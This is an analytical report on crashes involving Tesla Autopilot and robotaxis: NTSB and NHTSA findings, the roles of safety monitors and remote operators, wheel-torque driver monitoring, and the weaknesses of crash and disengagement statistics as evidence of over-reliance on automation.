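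The 17 crashes in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) fall into three groups. Someone else caused eight of them, such as a bus that sideswiped a stationary robotaxi or a scooter rider who bumped into one from behind. In two, an employee was driving the Tesla remotely. In the other seven, the car was driving itself and made contact with something. Two of these seven provide little evidence about supervision, because a dog ran in front of one car and another hit a curb while pulling over with a punctured tyre.

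The remaining five are more interesting because the car touched something that had been standing still. The table shows how far each car would have travelled before stopping if a person with a brake pedal had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 0.7 g. These are the same assumptions as those above for an ordinary driver in Tempe.

| What the car touched | Speed (mph) | Distance needed to stop (feet) |
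|---|---|---|
| Trailer hitch sticking out into the street | 18 | 55 |
| Metal chain at a parking-lot entrance | 6 | 15 |
| Bed of a parked tow truck | 4 | 10 |
| Corner of a curb, while reversing | 2 | 5 |
| Wooden electrical pole, while reversing | 1 | 2 |

In every case except the trailer hitch, someone who saw the problem from a car's length away could have stopped the car in time. But the problem may have been hard to see. The tow truck touched the robotaxi's left mirror, on the far side of the car from a monitor in the passenger seat, and the pole was behind the car. A monitor could have been watching closely and misjudged a gap of a few inches. He could also have been reading his messages, or he could have noticed that the gap was tight and trusted the car to have measured it, which would be over-reliance without distraction.

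Tesla's accounts do not help to choose between these explanations, because they record that a monitor was present, and usually whether there were passengers, but not where the monitor was looking, whether he saw the obstacle, or whether he tried to stop the car. Removing the redactions revealed useful information about how the crashes happened, but almost nothing about how well the monitors supervised the cars.

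Crashes with monitors on board have since become a minority of Tesla's total. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes that the company had reported to NHTSA by the end of September 2026. Monitors were on board in 19 of them, only two more than in the accounts published in May. The other 24 involved cars without a monitor, which Tesla began to run in January 2026. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives the same total and a median speed of 1 mph. It also describes one of the newer crashes with a monitor on board, in which a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, drove into a large water-filled pothole in a parking lot at 5 mph in August 2026.

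The numbers cannshow whether monitors made the cars safer. A comparison would need the miles driven with and without monitors on similar streets. In October 2026, Tesla published a figure of 3.11 million driverless miles, but AutoGuide notes that the figure excludes miles driven with monitors.

### Remote operators

Two crashes in the Austin accounts were a different kind of failure, because a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a robotaxi had stopped at the side of the street and did not start again, so the monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned left, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor suffered a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

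Press accounts differ on where the monitors sat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* puts them in the passenger seat, which fits Electrek's account of how Tesla set up the service. The seat matters because a monitor behind the wheel could have braked when the remote operator drove toward the fence. Neither account establishes whether the monitor tried to intervene, or whose job that was while the remote operator was driving.

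Three more such crashes have happened since. Electrek (2026) reported one in Houston in May, when the car hit a tree stump. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a later Electrek article, adds two from August. One remote operator drove a car into a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph, and another hit a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph.

According to Motorhead, in four of the five crashes the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the remote operator took over. Those operators were not reacting to a sudden emergency, and over-reliance on automation is a poor explanation for their crashes. The crashes show that a person can take over a stationary car, with time to think, and still drive it into a fence. They are too few to show how often this happens. Electrek points out that Tesla does not disclose how many times its remote operators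 intervene, so the crash rate per intervention could be very high or fairly low.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had not used remote driving of this kind. Its remote staff make suggestions that the car's software can accept or reject. The company has a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but said it had used the tool only in training. In more than 2,700 reports by Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, Motorhead found no crash in which a remote operator was driving.

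Remote driving also complicates the federal data. In all five reports, Tesla recorded its automated system as "verified engaged", although a person was driving. In two, it also omitted the remote operator from the driver-type field, so only the written account shows who was in control. Anyone relying on the data fields alone would wrongly attribute human mistakes to the automation.

### Test drivers in the Cybercab

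Some trial crashes are not in the ADS data. Tesla tests Cybercab prototypes in several states with a steering wheel and an employee behind it, and AutoGuide found four crashes involving these cars in September 2026. Tesla had filed all four as Level 2 crashes, which seems to conflict with NHTSA's practice of classifying prototypes by what the finished version is meant to do.

The crash that appears most serious of the four happened on a highway in Philadelphia, where a Cybercab travelling at 53 mph collided with a passenger car at about 10 p.m. The report lists the injuries as unknown. In Austin, a crash with an SUV at 5 mph put someone in hospital with a minor injury, and in Lehi, Utah, a crash at 11 mph caused a minor injury that needed no hospital treatment. In the fourth crash, in Tampa, the Cybercab was stationary. Tesla redacted all four written accounts, so the public cannot tell who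 hit whom or whether the test driver was watching. With that information, the crashes would have been a useful test of paid supervision at higher speeds, since each car had a test driver with conventional controls.

### The crashes that operators prevent

None of the crashes described here is like the one in Tempe, where video showed the supervisor looking away as the car drove towards a person. This is weaker evidence of good supervision than it seems, because crash reports omit operators' successes and most of their failures.

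The number of crashes in a trial is the number of errors that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, multiplied by the share that operators miss. Ten crashes could mean 1,000 errors of which operators missed 1 percent, or 20 errors of which they missed half. The cars are much more dangerous in the first case, but the operators are supervising them far better. Crash rates alone therefore don't show how well operators did their job. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* warns that, because operators intervened, crash rates in trials don't reflect the true safety of the automation either.

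Crash reports leave out failures that, by luck, don't cause a crash. CBS News reported that weeks after Tesla's launch, while its robotaxis still carried monitors, NHTSA contacted the company about videos of the cars driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly. Driving on the wrong side of the road is more worrying than scraping a mirror, but it produces no crash report if nothing is coming the other way.

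California requires companies to report each year how often their test cars dropped out of autonomous mode, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). These disengagement counts would give the operators' miss rate if each disengagement represented a crash that an operator had prevented. One crash and 99 disengagements would then mean that operators had missed 1 percent of the dangerous errors.

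Real disengagements are much harder to interpret. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls them a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. In the reports it discusses, Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose from 5,600 to 11,000 miles. That increase could come from better software, easier routes, a narrower definition of what to report, or operators who had become more willing to let the car continue.

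The last possibility makes the statistic particularly unsuitable for studying over-reliance. An operator who watches television for an hour takes over less often than one who watches the road, which improves her company's figures. In Tempe, the automation ran for 19 minutes without interruption before the car hit Elaine Herzberg, and until the final fraction of a second, those minutes would have looked like good performance.

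Companies can collect better data than they publish. When an Uber operator took over, the car's tablet showed two icons for ten seconds. The operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if the car had only behaved oddly. This separates necessary takeovers from cautious ones, but it relies on a quick judgement by the operator, whose own performance is in question. Waymo's simulations are more rigorous because they estimate which takeovers prevented a collision. However, they depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and simulating only takeovers cannot identify cases where an operator should have taken over but didn't.

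The most direct measure would be a random sample of cabin video from ordinary shifts. Uber had the cameras to do this, but it kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody knows how many operators it found watching the road.

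## What did investigators find in the fatal Tesla Autopilot crashes?

The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes that happened between 2016 and 2019 with Autopilot on. Three of them killed the Tesla's driver. The fourth, in Culver City, California, hurt nobody, but the NTSB reached much the same conclusion about it. Investigators judged the Tesla drivers' attention mainly from the torque on the steering wheel and from what the drivers failed to do, whereas in Tempe a camera had recorded where the operator was looking.

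Autopilot combined Tesla's adaptive cruise control with its lane-centring feature, Autosteer. The driver switched them on one after the other. If the car detected no torque on the steering wheel for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one, and finally slowed to a stop.

### Two crossing trucks in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 2015 Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man who was alone in the car. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

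The car's sensors were poorly suited to detecting a truck from the side. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the camera's software recognised vehicles using a large set of images of their backs, and the radar targeted vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Automatic emergency braking activated only if both sensors detected a vehicle. A trailer crossing the road fit neither sensor's criteria, so the car gave no warning and kept its speed.

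The driver had a much better chance of seeing the truck. The day was clear, the road was straight, and he came over a slight crest 1,132 feet before the point of impact, which gave him up to 10.4 seconds at 74 mph. The truck was in his way for less time than that, because it began its turn after the car came over the crest, according to a witness. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. With the 1.5-second reaction time and 0.7 g braking assumed above for Tempe, a car at 74 mph needs about 425 feet to stop. At that speed, it covers 425 feet in 3.9 seconds, so he could have looked away for the first three of the seven seconds and still have stopped.

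Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and during that time the car detected torque on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in total. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed with the first chime six times, but never sounded the second. The driver seems to have touched the wheel when an alert came and let go soon after. Above 45 mph, the first message could take one to five minutes to appear, and he once went nearly six minutes between alerts without the car detecting his hands.

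Nobody knows what he was doing instead of watching the road. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and his phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash. The phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for investigators to reach a conclusion from them. His last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before impact.

In its formal findings, the Board stated that investigators could not determine why he was inattentive. Yet in its statement of probable cause, it attributed the inattention to "overreliance on vehicle automation". Both statements can be true if over-reliance explains why he felt able to look away but not what he was looking at. The evidence for over-reliance is that he went long periods without touching the wheel and used Autopilot on roads it was not meant for.

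The roads the driver chose are only limited evidence against him, because Tesla's own software treated Highway 27A as suitable. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads" (limited-access roads are those that traffic joins and leaves only by ramps). Before he reached Highway 27A, the driver had used Autopilot for almost half an hour on a two-lane road with no divider. The car's software classed that road as "non-preferred", but its only restriction was to limit his speed to 5 mph above the posted limit. It classed Highway 27A as "preferred" because the highway had a median, even though side roads and driveways joined it, and would have let him drive at 90 mph there. Christopher Hart, a member of the Board, pointed out in a separate statement that Highway 27A is arguably a highway, and that very few owners read the manual.

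The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as probable causes. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

Nearly three years later, another Tesla drove under a crossing semitrailer. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a 2018 Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, where the limit was 55 mph. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The car's 50-year-old driver, who was on his usual route to work, did not brake or steer, and he died in the crash.

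Although this car had eight cameras, Tesla told investigators that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the camera and radar had never detected a matching object. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla acknowledged that neither the collision warning nor AEB was designed for crossing traffic. The road was also poorly suited to Autopilot, with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles.

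The driver had turned on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no torque on the wheel. It gave no alert, because at that speed the first one would have come after about 25 seconds without torque, or nearly half a mile of driving.

The evidence of over-reliance is much weaker here than at Williston. Ten seconds of Autosteer is too short for a driver to get bored and stop paying attention, so any excessive trust must have come from earlier trips. The driver had bought the car in December, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. Perhaps he turned it on so he could do something else. Or he might have been facing the road and failed to notice the truck in the dark, although the trailer had lights and reflective tape. The NTSB wrote in its discussion that his disengagement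 was "likely due to overreliance", but it left out "likely" in its statement of probable cause.

He also had little time to react. A security camera recorded another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck began to cross only after that. An ordinary driver needs about 380 feet to stop from 69 mph, compared with 265 feet from 55 mph. At 69 mph, a car covers 380 feet in 3.7 seconds, so an attentive driver would have had to react almost at once to stop short of the trailer. He could still have reduced the impact by braking later, or perhaps steered clear. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, which is reasonable if evasive action includes slowing and steering.

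The Board again found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's over-reliance on automation. This time it also blamed Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA for not developing a way to check that carmakers set such limits.

### Two freeway crashes in California

The California crashes happened on freeways, where there is no cross traffic. On 22 January 2018, a 2014 Model S was following a large SUV or pickup in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City. A fire truck was parked diagonally across the lane ahead because its crew was attending an earlier collision, according to NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*. Fortune (2019) reported that the truck's emergency lights were flashing. After the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the Tesla sped up and hit the fire truck at 31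 mph.

This kind of cruise control is supposed to accelerate when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, which is dangerous if the car fails to detect a stationary vehicle further on. Engineers call this situation a cut-out, and NHTSA had identified it a year earlier as one that Level 2 systems could not yet handle. The Tesla sounded a collision warning, but MediaPost's *Tesla Was On Autopilot When It Hit Fire Truck* reports that the warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 feet away.

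The driver survived and could be interviewed, so more is known about him. He was distracted by the radio, a bagel and coffee, and possibly a phone, and never saw the fire truck, according to E&E News' *Feds: Tesla’s Autopilot design at fault in crash*. His hands were off the wheel when the car crashed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla car was on Autopilot when it hit a Culver City firetruck* (2019). The fire truck may have been hidden until the vehicle ahead changed lanes, but a driver steering for himself would have had more reason to look up at that moment. According to ISHN's summary, the NTSB's probable cause included his inattention, his over-reliance on Autopilot, his failure to follow Tesla's guidance, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

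Two months later, on 23 March 2018, Autopilot itself steered a car towards the hazard. A 2017 Model X was heading south in a carpool lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View. An exit lane split off to its left, leaving a widening triangle of unmarked pavement between the two lanes. The triangle ended at a concrete barrier with a crash attenuator in front, a device that crumples to absorb the force of a collision. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's data.

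The Tesla was at first travelling at about 65 mph, 83 feet behind another car. Its driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph and chosen the shortest following distance. Autosteer turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the triangle, 5.9 seconds before impact and about 560 feet from the attenuator. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the Tesla was fully inside the triangle and no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the set speed. It hit the attenuator at 71 mph. It did not alert the driver when it left its lane or warn of a collision, and AEB did not activate. Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect such an object.

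The driver could still have prevented the crash when the car was inside the triangle. Allowing for the acceleration, a driver who began to react then would have stopped in about 345 feet, and the attenuator was 375 feet away. A small steering correction two seconds earlier would have been enough. But the car detected no torque on the wheel from the time it steered left until impact, and the driver never braked.

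The NTSB thought a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. Its statement of probable cause listed Autopilot's steering first, then the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and over-reliance on Autopilot. The NTSB added that the car's ineffective monitoring of his engagement had facilitated his "complacency and inattentiveness". He would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working, but another crash had damaged it 11 days earlier and the state had not repaired it.

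The driver's family said after the crash that he had complained about Autopilot steering towards this same barrier. In the service records described by the NTSB, he reported a different problem to Tesla's service centre on 6 March, a navigation fault that had stopped the cruise control from working. Staff could not reproduce it. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the car or the road as a factor.

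If his family was right, he knew that Autopilot could fail at this place and was still looking at his phone when he got there, so ignorance of its limits cannot explain the crash. He may have trusted the car everywhere else and lost track of where he was, or he may have believed that the new software Tesla installed during the service visit had fixed the problem. Either way, he would have been relying too much on a system he had already seen fail.

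### What the crashes have in common

The table compares the four cases. The times to react are approximate and do not all start from the same kind of event.

| | Williston | Culver City | Mountain View | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Highway with side roads | Freeway | Freeway | Highway with side roads |
| Speed at impact | 74 mph | 31 mph | 71 mph | 69 mph |
| Hazard | Crossing semitrailer | Stationary fire truck | Attenuator in front of a barrier | Crossing semitrailer |
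| Time to react | At least 7 seconds | From when the vehicle ahead changed lanes | 5.9 seconds after Autosteer turned left | Just under 4 seconds |
| Driver's activity | Unknown | Radio, bagel and coffee | Probably a phone game | Unknown |
| Hands | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | Off the wheel at impact | Not detected for the last 5.9 seconds | Not detected for the last 7.7 seconds |
| Alerts | Seven messages and six chimes about the wheel, no collision warning | Collision warning 0.49 seconds before impact | No collision warning | None |
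| Probable cause | Truck driver's failure to yield, car driver's over-reliance | Driver's inattention and over-reliance, Autopilot's design | Autopilot's steering, driver's distraction and over-reliance | Truck driver's failure to yield, car driver's over-reliance |

In every case, the driver failed to respond to a hazard that Autopilot could not handle. Tesla's Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's cruise control and steering, and a message reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel every time they switched Autopilot on.

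Monitoring by wheel torque failed in two ways. In Williston, the system worked as Tesla intended and the driver responded to each alert, but the alerts did not make him watch the road. In Delray Beach, the crash came before the first alert was due. Shorter alert intervals would have helped the Williston driver more than the Delray Beach driver. In 2017, the NTSB cited a United Nations rule on lane-keeping systems that called for a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. That warning would still have come too late in Delray Beach.

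Torque is also an unreliable sign of whether someone is holding the wheel. In its Williston report, the NTSB wrote that the weight of a driver's hands was enough to register, but in its Mountain View report it accepted that hands could rest on the wheel without registering. The hands-off times in the table are therefore upper limits. A driver with his hands in his lap may also still have been watching the road.

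Only the two Florida crashes happened on a type of road that Autopilot was not meant for. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. Such a restriction could have prevented both Florida crashes if it took account of side roads and not just medians. It would have made no difference in Culver City, and probably none in Mountain View, because Interstate 405 and Highway 101 are the kind of road that Tesla recommended.

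Tesla disagreed with the recommendation. It told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them, and that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. This is consistent with the definition of Level 2, but it relies on drivers staying attentive, and these four did not. Five other carmakers told the NTSB how they would improve their monitoring of drivers. Only Tesla sent no formal reply on monitoring, although it had shortened the time before its alerts.

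Four crashes cannot show how often drivers using Autopilot stop watching the road, or whether the system makes driving more dangerous overall. The NTSB chooses cases it expects to learn from, and it does not investigate uneventful trips. Tesla told Fortune in 2019 that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot and were safer with it than without it, but the four investigations did not test that claim.

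### Why NHTSA found no defect

NHTSA opened an investigation (PE16-007) into Autopilot and Tesla's automatic emergency braking on 28 June 2016, seven weeks after the Williston crash. The investigation covered 43,781 cars. The agency closed it on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect trend, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

NHTSA assessed Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) mainly by comparing it with other carmakers' systems. It asked a dozen manufacturers whether their systems were designed to brake for crossing vehicles, and none said yes. It also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a target crossing its path. Tesla's AEB was therefore as good as the industry's best at the time, and it had not malfunctioned at Williston.

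NHTSA accepted that a product can be defective if owners foreseeably misuse it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk, and it ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or use Autopilot on the wrong roads, and NHTSA judged that the company had dealt with the unreasonable risks. The agency also gave weight to a September 2016 update that alerted drivers sooner and locked them out of Autopilot after too many alerts. Three alerts were enough to trigger the lockout, so the Williston driver, who had six chimes, would probably have lost Autopilot under this rule.

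The agency also looked at other Autopilot crashes in which airbags had deployed. Most had developed in less than three or four seconds, whereas the Williston driver seemed to have been distracted for at least seven. The agency called such long distractions "uncommon, but foreseeable". General Motors research had found that, with this kind of automation, most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. But even a short glance can be fatal if a hazard appears during it, and the Delray Beach driver had only about four seconds to react.

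The best-known figure in NHTSA's report is an almost 40 percent drop in the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed after Tesla installed Autosteer, but it is weak evidence that using Autosteer is safe. NHTSA explained in a footnote that the figure covers all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. Only about a third of the cars had been driven before they had Autopilot, so the before and after miles also came from partly different cars.

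Eight months later, the NTSB reached a much more critical conclusion about the Williston crash from much the same facts. NHTSA had asked whether the car worked as designed, whether it was as good as its competitors, and whether Tesla had taken reasonable precautions, while the NTSB asked whether the design was suitable for drivers who are bad at monitoring automation.

NHTSA's comparison with other carmakers also supports the NTSB's case, because if no system on the market could brake for crossing traffic, there was more reason to keep Autopilot off roads that had it. NHTSA noted that Autopilot had no restrictions by road type and listed such restrictions among the things designers should consider, but did not treat their absence as a defect. It also wrote that manufacturers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind". By that standard, a check that a driver could pass by touching the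 wheel for a few seconds deserved more criticism than it got.

In its Mountain View report, the NTSB said that NHTSA had failed to investigate thoroughly how drivers were misusing Autopilot and whether the monitoring worked. The NTSB also repeated Sumwalt's criticism that NHTSA was too reactive. NHTSA later examined Autopilot again, reviewing 956 crashes, and Tesla issued a recall in 2023.

The NTSB thought the recurring problems went beyond one company's product. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists common findings from the agency's automation cases, including inadequate wheel monitoring and the lack of any performance standard for partial automation or driver monitoring.

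### The Key Largo verdict

None of these investigations determined who was liable, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for another Autopilot crash between the driver and the company.

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the SUV.

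McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake if something was in its way. He described his over-reliance himself, whereas the NTSB had to infer other drivers' over-reliance from torque readings. He gave this account after the crash, and a driver who has killed someone has a motive to shift some of the blame to the car. That motive was weaker than usual because he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking.

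In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, which included about $43 million as its share of the $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Like the NTSB, the jury held that a driver's inattention did not excuse the design of the system he was using. Tesla said it would appeal.

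## How large is the pattern across hundreds of crashes?

By the time of the Key Largo verdict, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. This investigation, EA22-002, ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and covered about two million cars. It followed an earlier investigation that NHTSA opened after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. The NTSB had studied a handful of crashes closely, and NHTSA could now check whether the same failures occurred in hundreds.

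### How NHTSA sorted the crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two batches of crashes that the agency reviewed. The first contained 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. Investigators examined these in detail, using video from the cars' own cameras, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and braking just before a crash. The second contained 510 crashes that companies had reported under the Standing General Order between August 2022 and August 2023. This batch is weaker evidence because investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes.

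| Category | Detailed batch | Supplemental batch | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Indeterminate | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
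| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three categories and set aside the other 489. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, the excluded crashes had too little data, were caused by another vehicle, happened with Autopilot off, or were unrelated to the investigation. They include the 75 crashes involving Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system.

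All 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA kept were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people. NHTSA also lists 49 injuries in this category, but it counted injuries only for the detailed batch, so the real number is probably higher. Frontal collisions were often severe because neither the car nor the driver slowed down, so the Tesla hit the obstacle at close to its full speed.

Frontal collisions made up 32 percent of the detailed batch but 13 percent of the supplemental one. NHTSA does not explain the drop. It may have occurred because the investigation began with Teslas hitting emergency vehicles, which are frontal collisions, while the second batch came from mandatory reports of all kinds of crashes. Tesla's software may also have improved. The overall figure of 22 percent partly reflects how NHTSA collected its crashes, so it is a poor estimate of how often Autopilot crashes involve an inattentive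 driver.

The slippery-road crashes provide the least evidence about drivers' attention. The car usually left its lane almost as soon as the tyres lost their grip, and even an alert driver might not have prevented the crash. Tesla advised owners not to use Autopilot in such conditions, so these drivers were misusing the system, but they may well have been watching the road.

### Hazards in plain view

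NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the 143 frontal collisions in the detailed batch to estimate how long before impact an engaged driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in the remaining eight.

Under the stopping assumptions used earlier, a 1.5-second reaction and braking at 0.7 g, a driver has to see a stationary object at least as many seconds ahead as the reaction time plus the car's speed divided by twice the deceleration. That is 3.0 seconds at 45 mph and 3.8 seconds at 70 mph. With five seconds, a driver could stop from just over 100 mph. So in the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for five seconds or more, a driver who was looking ahead should have been able to stop from any ordinary speed. In the 42 crashes with two to five seconds, whether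 the driver could have stopped depends on how fast the car was going.

These times somewhat favour NHTSA's case, because a driver can see an object before recognising it as a hazard. A truck waiting at a side road may be in view for ten seconds and become a threat only when it pulls out. NHTSA's summary does not explain how investigators timed such cases. A stationary vehicle on a dark road can also be hard to distinguish from a moving one until the driver is close. Some of the 59 drivers probably had less time to react than the reported figures, though this seems unlikely to account for most of them.

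NHTSA also examined 135 incidents where the data recorded the driver's response. In 82 percent, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent the same was true of steering. In at least 60 percent, therefore, the driver neither braked nor steered a second or more before impact. Braking at 0.7 g for one second reduces speed by only about 15 mph, so most of these drivers could have done little by then to reduce the severity of the crash.

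Sudden hazards explain few of the late reactions. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will brake less than a second before impact only if the hazard appears less than 2.5 seconds before impact. Few hazards in the timed crashes can have appeared that late, unless a large share of the two-to-five-second group fell at its lower end. In one of NHTSA's examples, a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a rural highway. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. The crash closely resembles the one at Williston seven years earlier.

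### Passing the attention check

According to NHTSA, the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. Before the recall, Autopilot checked engagement mainly by detecting torque on the steering wheel, which a distracted driver can easily supply.

The checks were also far apart compared with how quickly a crash develops. The Delray Beach crash, for example, came before the first alert was due. Most of the hazards NHTSA timed were visible for less than ten seconds, so a driver could pass one check, look away, and hit something before the next. To catch that lapse, a system would have to detect within a few seconds that the driver had looked away.

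NHTSA compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. In the other cars NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when the driver nudged the wheel, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the nudge, and Autosteer switched off if the driver pushed harder. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. It also objected that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the car too much, although its summary gives no measurement of the name's effect.

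This steering design also helps explain the 111 crashes in which the driver switched off Autosteer by accident. The cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered it. In 43 of the 55 cases in the detailed batch, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's input overrode Autosteer. These drivers were relying on a feature that was no longer on. Engineers call such mistakes about which functions are running mode confusion. The torque check may have contributed, since it required drivers to put some force on the wheel but too much force turned Autosteer off, though NHTSA does not make this connection.

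### Did trust cause the late reactions?

The braking and steering figures are good evidence that many drivers were not watching the road, but much weaker evidence of why. A driver who was drunk, exhausted or in the habit of texting might have missed the same hazard in an ordinary car. In its two summaries, NHTSA refers to a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It infers this gap from the crashes and the car's design, without citing any driver's own account of what he had expected.

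Another problem with the 82 percent figure is that people who brake in time don't usually crash. Suppose 1,000 drivers using Autopilot come up behind a stopped car, and 990 of them brake early enough. Nearly all of the ten who crash will have braked late or not at all. If 100 had crashed instead, that share would be about the same, although drivers would be failing ten times as often. We should therefore expect a high proportion of late braking in almost any collection of frontal collisions, including those of cars with no automation. To show that Autopilot makes drivers slower to react, NHTSA would have needed a comparison group, such as similar collisions in Teslas that people were steering themselves, but neither summary provides one.

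The 19 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least ten seconds are the best evidence in the study that automation contributed, even if some of those drivers were careless and did not particularly trust the car. Someone steering by hand who looks down for ten seconds will often drift out of the lane long before reaching a stopped vehicle, and most people know this and look up sooner. Lane centring removes that risk, so a driver can look away for much longer before anything goes wrong.

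NHTSA had to decide whether Autopilot's design allowed foreseeable misuse that led to avoidable crashes, which did not require proving that drivers trusted the system too much. It found that such misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In its December 2023 recall filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to find out whether the recall had worked.

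### Tesla's crash rates

Even 211 frontal collisions could be a small number for a system that people use for billions of miles. Tesla has long made this argument, publishing crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot and saying that drivers are safer when they use it. If the comparison were sound, Autopilot could prevent more crashes than it causes even if some drivers rely on it too much.

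The most basic objection is that drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose, for example, that a car crashes once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways, Autopilot would have 32.5 crashes per 100 million miles. If only 30 percent of manual miles are on highways, manual driving would have 77.5. Autopilot would then seem to cut the crash rate by more than half, even though it had no effect.

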